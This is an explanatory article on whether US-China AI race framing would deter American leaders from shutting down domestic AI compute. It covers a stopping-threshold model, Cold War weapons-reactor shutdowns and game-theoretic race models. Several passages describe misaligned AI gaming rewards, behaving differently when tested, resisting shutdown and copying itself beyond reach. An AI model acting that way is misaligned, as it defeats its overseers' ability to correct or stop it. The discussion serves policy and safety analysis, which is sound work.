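# Would the AI race with China stop the United States from shutting down its own AI compute?

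## The argument and the decision it describes

Many people argue that political leaders who think slowing AI at home would help China will not shut down AI computing in their own country, even if they suspect that a system running there is dangerous. The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and American politicians, executives and commentators often describe the two countries as being in a race. This race framing treats any loss of speed by one country as a gain for the other. President Trump's administration has made it policy, with the stated aim of AI dominance, meaning that the United States stays ahead of every other country in AI.

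The framing crosses party lines. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, objected to colleagues who wanted to restrain Trump's approach. Slowing innovation, Liccardo (2026) wrote in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, would ensure that China writes the rules for the next century. In June 2026, Lilla Nora Kiss of the National Association of Scholars wrote in The Washington Times that with China only months behind, American hesitation is itself a strategic advantage for China. Neither was discussing a system that had started to misbehave, but people who fear a refusal to stop ask how a leader who thinks this way would respond to a warning from inside an American data center.

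### Misaligned systems and the machines that run them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026. Its developer first trains it, using huge amounts of data and computation to adjust the model's internal settings until its outputs improve, and then runs it for customers or its own staff. Training and running a model both require many specialized chips, which companies house in data centers, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A country's domestic AI compute is the chips and data centers on its own soil that train and run AI systems. Data centers of all kinds used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy projects that they will use 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalling on AI helps China. Unchecked growth shifts the bill to families*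 (2026).

A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this can happen. Developers reward behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. A system that behaves well throughout training may still have any of a wide range of goals, because many goals produce the same good behavior while it is being graded. Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior in response. None of this requires malice or consciousness. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warns in its newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that models could act in ways that are catastrophic for people if they pursue goals with determination and those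 goals do not fully match human interests.

So the evidence will usually be incomplete, and misalignment will be suspected rather than proven. An engineer might find a strange log entry, or a model might get around a restriction, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. A leader who insists on proof may be waiting for evidence that no available test can provide.

Loss of control is a later and worse condition, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. Misalignment is one cause, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control in other ways too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident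 Management*, gives the examples of a society too dependent on its AI systems to switch them off and many AI agents interacting faster than people can supervise. A shutdown is most useful before control is lost, while the system may be misaligned but its operators can still turn it off.

### Five levels of stopping

"Shutting down AI compute" can refer to actions of very different size.

| Action | What stops | What carries on |
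|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Public access to a new model | The developer's own use of that model, and all older models |
| Withdraw a model | Customers' use of a released model | Internal use, unless the order covers it, and every other model |
| Halt one training or internal run | One job on one set of chips | The rest of the company's computing |
| Power down a facility | Everything in one data center | Other sites, including any that hold copies |
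| Pause the whole industry | Frontier development, or the building of data centers, across the country | Existing models, depending on the terms |

Most of the public argument concerns an industry-wide pause. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers. Kimball attacked the idea in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused construction of large AI data centers in her state, critics again warned of losing ground to China, Fox Business reported in *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* (2026). Leavy (2026) made the same charge against a single company in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, which criticized a proposal to deliberately slow frontier AI development.

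None of these measures is designed to switch off a particular machine that is already running. A ban on new construction, for example, would not stop a dangerous model running in an existing building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats training, running and post-training (the further tuning of a trained model) as activities that authorities must be able to restrict separately. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training do little, and authorities have to stop the model from running.

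That task may require only halting one run or powering down one facility. Gruetzemacher proposes a graduated response to an AI system that works against human control. Operators first monitor the system more closely and isolate it. If that fails, authorities shut down networks and deny the system computing power. They cut electricity supplies only to prevent an existential catastrophe, because of the damage it would do. Early in this sequence, nearly all of the American AI industry would still be operating, and the national lead might shrink by only a few weeks of one company's work.

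A politician's rejection of a national moratorium is therefore weak evidence of how the same politician would handle one suspect run. It is still some evidence, because a leader under pressure may not distinguish between the two, and because stopping a model with copies at many sites could require a broad shutdown.

### From belief to inaction

Written out in order, the argument runs as follows:

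1. Leaders believe that the race is decisive, so that whoever leads in AI gains lasting power over the other side.
2. They believe that a stop costs the lead, meaning the distance, usually measured in months, between one country's best AI systems and the rival's.
3. These beliefs raise the amount of evidence they demand before they stop a system.
4. They therefore act too late, or never.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the AI race would be militarily decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to the technological edge of the American-led coalition that destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. A leader who accepts that comparison would consider falling behind much worse than a commercial setback.

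The belief that a stop would lose the United States its lead rests on an assumption about how China would respond. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* (2026) says flatly that China would not reciprocate an American slowdown and that the slowdown would be harmful. By contrast, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economic life, and that a country that wants to compete should treat resilience and risk management as core parts of its strategy. If he is right, a well-timed stop could protect the lead.

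*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes a sharper attack on the case for dropping AI rules to win the race. It rejects three assumptions behind that case: that a technological lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. These objections challenge the policy, but they don't refute the prediction about how leaders would act. A president who believes that a pause would lose the race has the same reason to keep AI compute running whether or not that belief is correct.

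The weakest step in the argument is from these beliefs to a higher demand for evidence. Aschenbrenner did not take that step. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use part of the lead for extra safety work. Someone can believe that the race is decisive and that stopping uses up lead time, and still think that safety work is what the lead time is for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current government thinks this way. It has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance and, in their judgment, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. The disagreement is partly about how seriously a given leader takes misalignment, which can't be inferred from race framing alone.

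Barnett and colleagues plan for a scenario in which leaders act too late, the "Last-minute Wake-up", where they take no substantial steps to halt AI development until the systems are very advanced and have already done substantial harm. Leaders could delay this long through ordinary inattention, even without a rival. An attempt to stop that late may fail. Rendall and colleagues argue that the only chance to stop a superintelligent system would come before it reached that level, since afterwards it would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown and could spread copies of itself over the internet.

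### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the argument is that leaders who see AI as a race will never stop a domestic system, at any level and on any evidence. Abiri describes a similar view, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. One clear case in which a government that sees AI as a race took its own country's system offline for safety would refute the strong version.

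The weak version predicts only that the race would raise the threshold for a shutdown and delay it. This is more plausible but much harder to test, because the tester has to estimate what the same leader would have done without a rival. In any given episode, race framing may have prevented a stop, caused one, or made no difference. It could cause one if, for example, a leader took a dangerous American model offline for fear that China could steal or exploit it.

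China's leaders face the same choice about their own AI compute. Their National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). It is not clear that they see themselves in the race that Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold.

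### How race framing could suppress a stop

The race could most directly prevent a shutdown by raising the burden of proof for ordering one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival. That is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million limit on the chance of catastrophe associated with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project. The warning is a forecast about officials' psychology, and the paper cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as a precedent.

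Officials who see a worrying test result may also keep their doubts to themselves for fear of being accused of helping China. In 2026 Sanders appeared with two Chinese academics to discuss existential risk from AI, and a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, described him as part of a coalition with the Chinese leadership to slow America down. The piece shows that people who voice such doubts risk this accusation, but it does not show that anyone has kept quiet as a result, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for deliberate pacing, according to the Center for AI Safety.

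Secrecy can also prevent a shutdown, even if officials would be willing to order one. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, and so to weaken public debate about the risks and cooperation on safety research. The people with authority to order a shutdown may then never see the evidence for one. Even now, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

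Finally, a government can leave the decision to the company. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Under that approach, the developer weighs the risk instead of a public official, with its own revenue and competitors in mind. The law does little to return the decision to the government. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report AI incidents, but The Future Society finds no federal plan for what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

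Because of silence, secrecy or delegation, a system can stay on even though no leader has knowingly accepted a large risk. A president might be willing to shut down a system over a 5% chance of catastrophe but never hear that someone had estimated 20%.

### The stopping threshold

The stopping threshold expresses the burden of proof as a number. It is the probability of catastrophic misalignment above which a leader would rather stop a system than let it run. The calculation below illustrates this with invented values, and only their relative sizes matter.

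Let p be the chance that the suspected system causes a catastrophe if it stays on, and L the loss from that catastrophe. Let V be the loss, as the leader judges it, if China takes the lead. The chance that China takes the lead is r₀ without a stop and r₁ with one. Let E be the economic cost of stopping.

If the system stays on, catastrophe follows with probability p. Otherwise China may still take the lead, with probability r₀. The expected loss is

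$$pL + (1-p)\,r_0V.$$

If the leader stops the system, the country pays E for certain and runs the risk r₁ of a Chinese lead, for an expected loss of E + r₁V. Stopping is better when this second sum is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{E + (r_1 - r_0)V}{L - r_0V}.$$

The numerator combines the economic cost of stopping with the added risk of losing the lead. The denominator is what the leader saves by avoiding the catastrophe.

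In this example, L = 100, E = 1 and r₀ = 0.1. One leader considers a Chinese lead half as bad as the catastrophe (V = 50) and thinks a stop would double the probability of that lead, to r₁ = 0.2. The loss from stopping is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, the saving is 100 − 5 = 95, and the threshold is 6.3%. A leader strongly influenced by race framing might set V at 90 and r₁ at 0.5. The loss from stopping is then 1 + 0.4 × 90 = 37, the saving is 91, and the threshold rises to 41%. If V is 50 and the pause is too short to change the race, r₁ equals r₀, only the economic cost is left, and the threshold falls to 1.1%.

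Two more cases separate the effects of the leader's beliefs.

| What the leader believes | V | r₁ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause is too short to affect the race | 50 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| A Chinese lead is bad, and a stop makes it a little likelier | 50 | 0.2 | 6.3% |
| A Chinese lead is nearly as bad as catastrophe, and a stop makes it a little likelier | 90 | 0.2 | 11% |
| A Chinese lead is bad, and a stop makes it an even chance | 50 | 0.5 | 22% |
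| A Chinese lead is nearly as bad as catastrophe, and a stop makes it an even chance | 90 | 0.5 | 41% |

With these numbers, believing that a stop would lose the lead raises the threshold more than believing that the lead is very valuable, which is a reason to distinguish between levels of stopping. Even a leader who sets V at 90 has a threshold of only about 1.1% for a halt too brief to change the race. Refusing such a halt would need some other explanation, such as a failure to distinguish stopping one run from a national pause.

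The strong version of the argument, that no evidence could justify a stop, requires a threshold of 100%. The threshold reaches 100% only when E + r₁V is at least as large as L. If a stop gives China an even chance of the lead, V must be at least 198, which means the leader has to think a Chinese lead is roughly twice as bad as the catastrophe.

The weak version requires much less to be true, and the harm it describes is a delay. Suppose investigators start with an estimate of 3% and new evidence doubles it every month. A leader with the 6.3% threshold stops the system after two months, when the estimate reaches 12%, while a leader with the 41% threshold stops it after four months, when the estimate reaches 48%. Whether the extra two months matter depends on what the system can do in them.

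Like race framing, a higher economic cost can raise the threshold. With V = 50 and r₁ = 0.2, increasing that cost from 1 to 10 raises the threshold from 6.3% to 16%, even if no one's view of China changes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the off switch to become more expensive to use over time. Gruetzemacher suggests preparation as a remedy, because decision-makers are more likely to authorize an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

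The formula assumes that a stop averts the catastrophe. If a stop works only half the time, the 6.3% threshold rises to about 12% and the 41% threshold to about 58%. If the system has already copied itself beyond its operators' reach, a stop may avert nothing, and then no value of p justifies one. A late suspicion can therefore be a weaker reason to stop than an early one, even when the evidence is stronger.

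It also assumes that China's system is safe. If a Chinese lead carried a one-in-five chance of the same catastrophe, the expected loss from that lead would rise from 50 to 60 and the threshold from 6.3% to 7.4%. If an American stop, or the evidence behind it, persuaded China to stop as well, r₁ would fall back toward r₀ and the threshold would fall toward 1.1%.

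## Weapons reactors closed for safety during the Cold War

Between January 1987 and November 1989, the US Department of Energy shut down all the reactors it used to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear warheads, then halted plutonium work at the plant that made bomb parts from it. Safety was a main reason each time. The United States was still in an arms race with the Soviet Union, and no agreement limited Soviet production in return. In February 1989, when the American reactors were already off, campaigners were still calling for limits on both sides, and Senator John Glenn told The Washington Post that he would support such limits. These shutdowns are the closest historical test of whether a government will switch off strategically important facilities while its rival keeps its own running.

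### A plutonium reactor after Chernobyl

The N Reactor, at the Hanford site in Washington State, made about 20% of the plutonium for American weapons. Like the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, it used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry off the heat, and it had no concrete dome that could contain an explosion. That July, Representative James Weaver of Oregon proposed closing the N Reactor until safety reviews were complete. The Energy Department and the White House objected that the reactor had a superb safety record and that the weapons program needed its plutonium, according to Physics Today's *DOE shuts N-Reactor for safety repairs but fears persist* (1987), and the proposal failed.

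Five months later the department decided to stop the reactor anyway. Its own three audits had found nothing drastic to fix, but it had also hired six outside experts, who thought a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was impossible or implausible but all warned that a smaller accident might release radioactivity. Their chairman, the nuclear engineer Louis Roddis, wanted the reactor shut unless someone decided that defense needs justified exposing the public to more danger than a commercial reactor would. The physicist Harold Lewis rejected the argument that 23 years without a mishap proved the reactor safe, because the worldwide industry had run for thousands of reactor-years before Chernobyl.

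The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down* reported that in December 1986 the department announced a six-month shutdown and $50 million of repairs. The reactor shut down in 1987 and, according to the Hanford Site, never ran again.

The sacrifice was smaller than the 20% suggests, because plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years and the country still had nearly all it had ever made. Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress in early 1988 that the nation was "awash in plutonium", according to Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* (1988).

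### The reactors that made tritium

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's explosive power, was a harder case. Nearly all of the roughly 22,000 American warheads used it. It decays quickly, and the only American source was three aging reactors, P, K and L, at Savannah River in South Carolina. On August 3, 1988, Herrington said that a country relying on nuclear deterrence must have a steady supply, and he proposed two new reactors that would make 150% of what the military then used, according to Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones* (1988). Two weeks later, none of the three existing reactors was running.

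*Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River, S.C* (Peach, 1988) is testimony to Congress by an official of its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). According to the testimony, operators began restarting the P reactor on August 7 after four months of earthquake-proofing. The chain reaction began with the control rods far from their predicted position. The discrepancy was about one and a half times the plant's previous record, and almost three times the size that would force a commercial reactor to shut down if it stayed unexplained. The operators carried on until the reactor lost power, and they shut it off on August 9.

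Du Pont, the contractor that ran the plant, blamed a faulty calculation. The department approved a restart the same day, although nobody had reviewed Du Pont's explanation. On August 10 the power rose slightly, and no one could establish why.

Safety inspectors from the department recommended a shutdown on August 15. The assistant secretary for safety could order one only if he found a "clear and present danger" or an imminent threat. He told GAO that he had decided the case met that test and had asked his staff to draft the order. His inspectors, unaware that he agreed with them, felt "backed in a corner" by colleagues who preferred to send Du Pont a stern letter. They withdrew their recommendation, so he dropped the order. The letter went out on August 17. Du Pont then recommended stopping the reactor, and the department agreed.

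Peach's chronology records a lot of confusion and deference, but nobody in it argues that the Soviet Union would gain from a shutdown. One reason may be that the shutdown was expected to last only 48 days. The other two reactors were already off for routine reasons. K was down for maintenance and safety work, and L stopped every summer because state rules required its cooling lake to stay below 90 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*.

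The United States went years without new tritium because the restart kept slipping, not because anyone chose that in August 1988. In October 1988 the department promised to start K in December. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) lists later target dates of September 1990, December 1990 and the summer of 1991. Testing had uncovered a large backlog of repairs, and about 84% of K's preventive maintenance was overdue. Once the reactors were off, the people who wanted to restart them had to show that the reactors were safe, and they repeatedly failed.

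The arms race did come up in the dispute over restarting the reactors. The Los Angeles Times reported that some in Congress feared the shutdown was a form of unilateral disarmament, a concern also raised in a presidential debate. In December 1988 the department said national security required it to run a reactor before the long-term safety work was finished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Cites National Security in Nuclear Reactor Restart* (1988). This fits the weak version of the argument. But the department's safety chief doubted that a reactor would be ready in 1989, and no reactor was ready that year.

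President George H. W. Bush's administration still insisted on restarting the K reactor as a point of principle, at a reported cost of more than $2 billion, according to Physics Today's *Severe Accident Scenarios at Issue in DOE Plan to Restart Reactor* (1991). The reactor ran briefly in 1992 and then closed for good, according to the advocacy group SRS Watch's *Major Savannah River Site (SRS) Public Interest Victories* (2023).

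### What the tritium stop cost

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the share of a stock left after *t* years is

$$2^{-t/12.3}.$$

About 5.5% of the tritium decays in a year, leaving 94.5%. In an arsenal of 22,000 warheads, that loss equals the tritium in about 1,200 of them. The table assumes that every warhead needs its 1988 share of tritium and that there is no reserve.

| Years without new tritium | Share left | Warheads it could fill |
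|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 20,800 |
| 5 | 75% | 16,600 |
| 15 | 43% | 9,400 |
| 18 | 36% | 8,000 |
| 24 | 26% | 5,700 |

In practice, the tritium supply had some slack. The department was still extracting tritium from lithium the reactors had already irradiated. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times that technicians refilled warheads only every four or five years, by which time 20% to 25% of the tritium had decayed with no apparent harm. He estimated that half the usual refill would keep a warhead working for at least two more years.

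After tritium production stopped in 1988, the United States met its needs by recovering the gas from warheads dismantled in arms reductions, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010). GAO had calculated in 1993 that the reductions would make supplies last through 2012. Regular production resumed in 2003, when a commercial power reactor in Tennessee began irradiating rods for the weapons program. The plant that extracts tritium from those rods opened at the end of 2006. NNSA (2006), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, said the plant restored the country's ability to make the gas after 18 years.

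Some of the warnings in 1988 were much too pessimistic. Pentagon sources told Physics Today that a critical tritium shortage could compromise national security by the next summer. But the government kept selling tritium commercially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), and by 1991 the department's own analyses found that there was enough for several years without starting any reactor. In August 1988 nobody could have counted on the later arms cuts, but other senior officials were already saying that autumn that there was no danger of a crisis in the next year. People who cite a race as a reason not to stop can overestimate the harm of stopping, and so set their threshold for stopping too high.

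### The raid on Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium triggers that detonate nuclear bombs. In October 1988 the department closed a building central to the plant's plutonium processing after an inspector and two workers received small doses of radiation. On June 6, 1989, about 70 FBI agents and Environmental Protection Agency staff arrived with a search warrant, the first time two federal agencies had raided another, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Then* (2014).

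The raid itself closed no part of the plant, authorities told the Los Angeles Times (1989). Plutonium work continued until November, the month the Berlin Wall fell, according to the encyclopedia article *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*. The department's official history, *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), instead says the raid prompted a sudden shutdown. The suspension was meant to let the department deal with safety and environmental problems, but the plant never made weapons parts again. This is the weakest of the three cases because the halt came as the rivalry was fading, though the raid does show that a strategic plant was not immune from the law.

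### Thirty years of unreported accidents

The record before 1986 supports the view that rivalry would prevent a shutdown. In 1985 a Du Pont supervisor listed the 30 most significant reactor incidents at Savannah River since 1957. In 1960 operators let a restarting reactor's power climb more than 12 times faster than the safe rate, and in 1970 two fuel rods melted inside a reactor. The public learned of the list in the autumn of 1988. Physics Today reported that Energy Department officials then admitted to withholding reports of serious accidents, and that top officials in the weapons agencies had routinely not been told. Glenn Seaborg, who once chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, did not recall hearing of many of the incidents.

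In *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, Forrest Remick (1988), vice chairman of the plant's safety advisory committee, denied that there had been a cover-up. He pointed out that the plant had run a formal incident-reporting system since 1967 and had sent the department regular reports for 20 years. The supervisor's list was an exercise in learning from experience, and Du Pont had presented it to Remick's committee in 1986.

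The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Reports could stop at the department's regional office, and Remick conceded that some officials in Washington had not known of the list. His reporting system also began ten years after the first incident on the list.

Rivalry with Moscow probably contributed to local managers' silence about reactor accidents. Robert Seamans, who had led one of the department's predecessors, speculated to Physics Today that the managers might have feared alarming the neighbors or suggesting that the system could not make enough plutonium and tritium. Herrington admitted that weapons production schedules had often taken priority over safety. So the idea of a race may have prevented shutdowns for three decades without any energy secretary having to refuse one. This is hard to prove because no one can say which incidents would have led Washington to close a reactor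 if it had known about them.

### Why the reactors went off, and why they stayed off

Chernobyl did the most to break the pattern. It led Herrington to bring in outside reviewers, and in October 1987 a National Research Council committee under Richard Meserve, a physicist and lawyer, found about 200 unresolved reactor incidents. The department had already cut power at Savannah River to 45% of capacity in anticipation of that report. By August 1988 its inspectors on site were prepared to recommend a shutdown. Its new outside advisory committee was less useful during the crisis. The chairman, John Ahearne, learned of the trouble at the P reactor from a newspaper reporter, a week after the department knew.

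Congressional hearings probably helped to prolong the stop, but they came too late to cause it. The main one took place on September 30, six weeks after the stop. There, the department's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, said the P reactor could restart within 45 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Steps for 'Rectifying Past Sins' to Delay Restart of A-Plant* reported that by mid-October, amid a public furor, he had postponed the restart until late 1989 and was talking of a moral obligation to "rectify past sins". Congress also created an independent safety board for the weapons plants.

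The thaw with Moscow better explains why the reactors stayed shut than why they were shut down in the first place. As late as 1990, the Bush administration planned to restart all three and build two more for over $8 billion, according to The Washington Post's *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut* (1993). The need for tritium then fell far enough that GAO's *Nuclear material* concluded the Energy Department had time to settle the safety questions before restarting any reactor. If the Cold War had continued, the pressure to run the K reactor with unfinished repairs would have grown every year as the tritium decayed.

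### Reactors compared with AI systems

These closures show that a government in an arms race can shut down its own strategic facilities for safety. How far this applies to AI depends on several differences between weapons reactors and AI compute.

Engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands a misaligned AI system. By 1991 they estimated the chance of a meltdown at Savannah River at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and they could compare the plant with commercial ones. This difference makes an AI shutdown less likely, because a leader who doubts that the hazard exists has an easy reason to wait. But experts disagreed about the risk at Savannah River too. An Energy Department source told Physics Today that the episode could, at worst, have ended in a Chernobyl-type calamity, while Remick likened the power rise to a car on cruise control drifting from 50 to 51 miles per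 hour. GAO concluded in hindsight that there had been no danger. The reactor was shut down because its operators had kept running it despite a reading they could not explain, which rules at commercial plants already prohibited. AI developers could adopt such a rule without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

A reactor accident would also have done most of its harm nearby. An AI catastrophe could be much more widespread, which is a reason to stop sooner. But closing the P reactor ended the danger it posed, and no Soviet reactor threatened South Carolina. Shutting down an American AI system would not protect Americans from a misaligned Chinese one, so a leader who expects China to carry on has less reason to stop.

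The United States had time to close its reactors because it already had warheads. It lost 2.8% of its tritium in a six-month stop, while a six-month pause in AI development could erase a lead of six months or less. The reactor closures are therefore poor evidence that a president would accept a long national pause. They are better evidence that a president would accept halting a single run for a few weeks, because the country's other AI models would keep working, as its warheads did.

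The government owned Savannah River, and Du Pont ran it without a fee, so the company lost no sales by recommending a shutdown. But an AI developer that switched off its best model would lose revenue, and perhaps customers, to domestic competitors as well as Chinese ones.

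## The AI race in theory and in political rhetoric, 2013 to 2024

The government owned the Cold War reactors, but private companies build AI, and they compete with one another as well as with China. In 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of how such competition affects safety. The paper assumed that the first true AI would be so powerful that every team would badly want to build it, and calculated how much safety each team would give up to win. American companies and officials began talking about an AI race with China about four years later.

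### How the model works

Each of n teams is assigned a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

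A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity corresponds to V/L in the formula for the stopping threshold, where V is the loss from a Chinese lead and L is the loss from catastrophe. A leader who sets V at 50 and L at 100 has an enmity of 0.5.

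The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because it gets s rather than s(1 − e). But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

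$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More enmity means less safety, because a team that hates losing will accept more risk of disaster for a better chance of winning. More teams also mean less safety. A larger μ means more, because when skill varies widely, cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows every other team's capability, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams, and the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

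### Two teams

Let capability range from 0 to 1. Team A has 0.8 and Team B has 0.5, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so A chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. A's score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. To beat that, B would have to cut its safety below 0.3. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B doesn't try to win.

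If A had chosen a safety level of 0.8, its score would have been 0. B could then have won with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get from A's victory. A cuts its safety level to 0.6 to prevent this.

If enmity doubles to 1, A's safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70%, even though neither team's capability has changed. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the gap shrinks to 0.1, the risk is 80%.

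The formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capability or their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses its precautions for an average race, while one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer. But when teams already know their own capability, learning their rival's as well can make the race safer. In the first row it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because some teams discover that they are far enough ahead to be careful. So the model doesn't imply that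 the United States would be safer knowing nothing about Chinese AI.

The number of competitors can matter as much as how hostile they are to each other. With μ and e both at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between nations.

### Adding a government that can stop a team

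The model includes no government or anyone else who can order a team to stop. Each team chooses its safety level once, knowing exactly how much risk that level carries, and no new evidence arrives during the race.

Suppose Team A's government gives such an order in the example's close race, where the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. Team A's safety level is 0.2, so racing on would be worth 0.2 to its country. If A stops and B, with no competitor left, moves to complete safety, A's country gets 0.5, so stopping is clearly better even though it concedes the race. But if B keeps the safety level of 0.1 it had under pressure, stopping is worth only 0.05. With the wider gap of 0.3, racing on is worth 0.6, so stopping can't be better. At an enmity of 1, stopping is worth nothing, whatever B's safety level.

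A close race therefore pushes developers to cut corners, but it can also strengthen a government's case for stopping them. It strengthens that case only if the rival slows down in response and the government prefers the rival's victory to disaster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the loss from catastrophe can exceed anything a state would gain by winning. When that loss is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. When it is low, and especially when the two states are nearly level, both race. In between, both would sometimes pause if they trusted each other, and sometimes the leader pauses while the laggard races on to overtake it. American opponents of a slowdown fear that last outcome. The model covers a national pause rather than a halt to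 a single training run.

### Rhetoric as a danger in itself

The 2013 model treats the gap between teams as a fact, but political leaders act on what they believe the gap to be, and speeches can change that belief. A president who hears that China is only months behind will act as if the gap were small, whether or not it is.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and proposed looking for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. Chatham House (2023), a London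 policy institute, worried that a government turning its strategy into rules might skip some ethical principles entirely if it thought an advantage was urgent enough.

These were predictions, and they are hard to check inside companies, where most decisions about safety are private. Lobbying leaves a better record.

### The China argument from 2017 to 2024

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. China planned to have an AI sector worth $150 billion by then, according to Foreign Policy (2018). The American contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest with China to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

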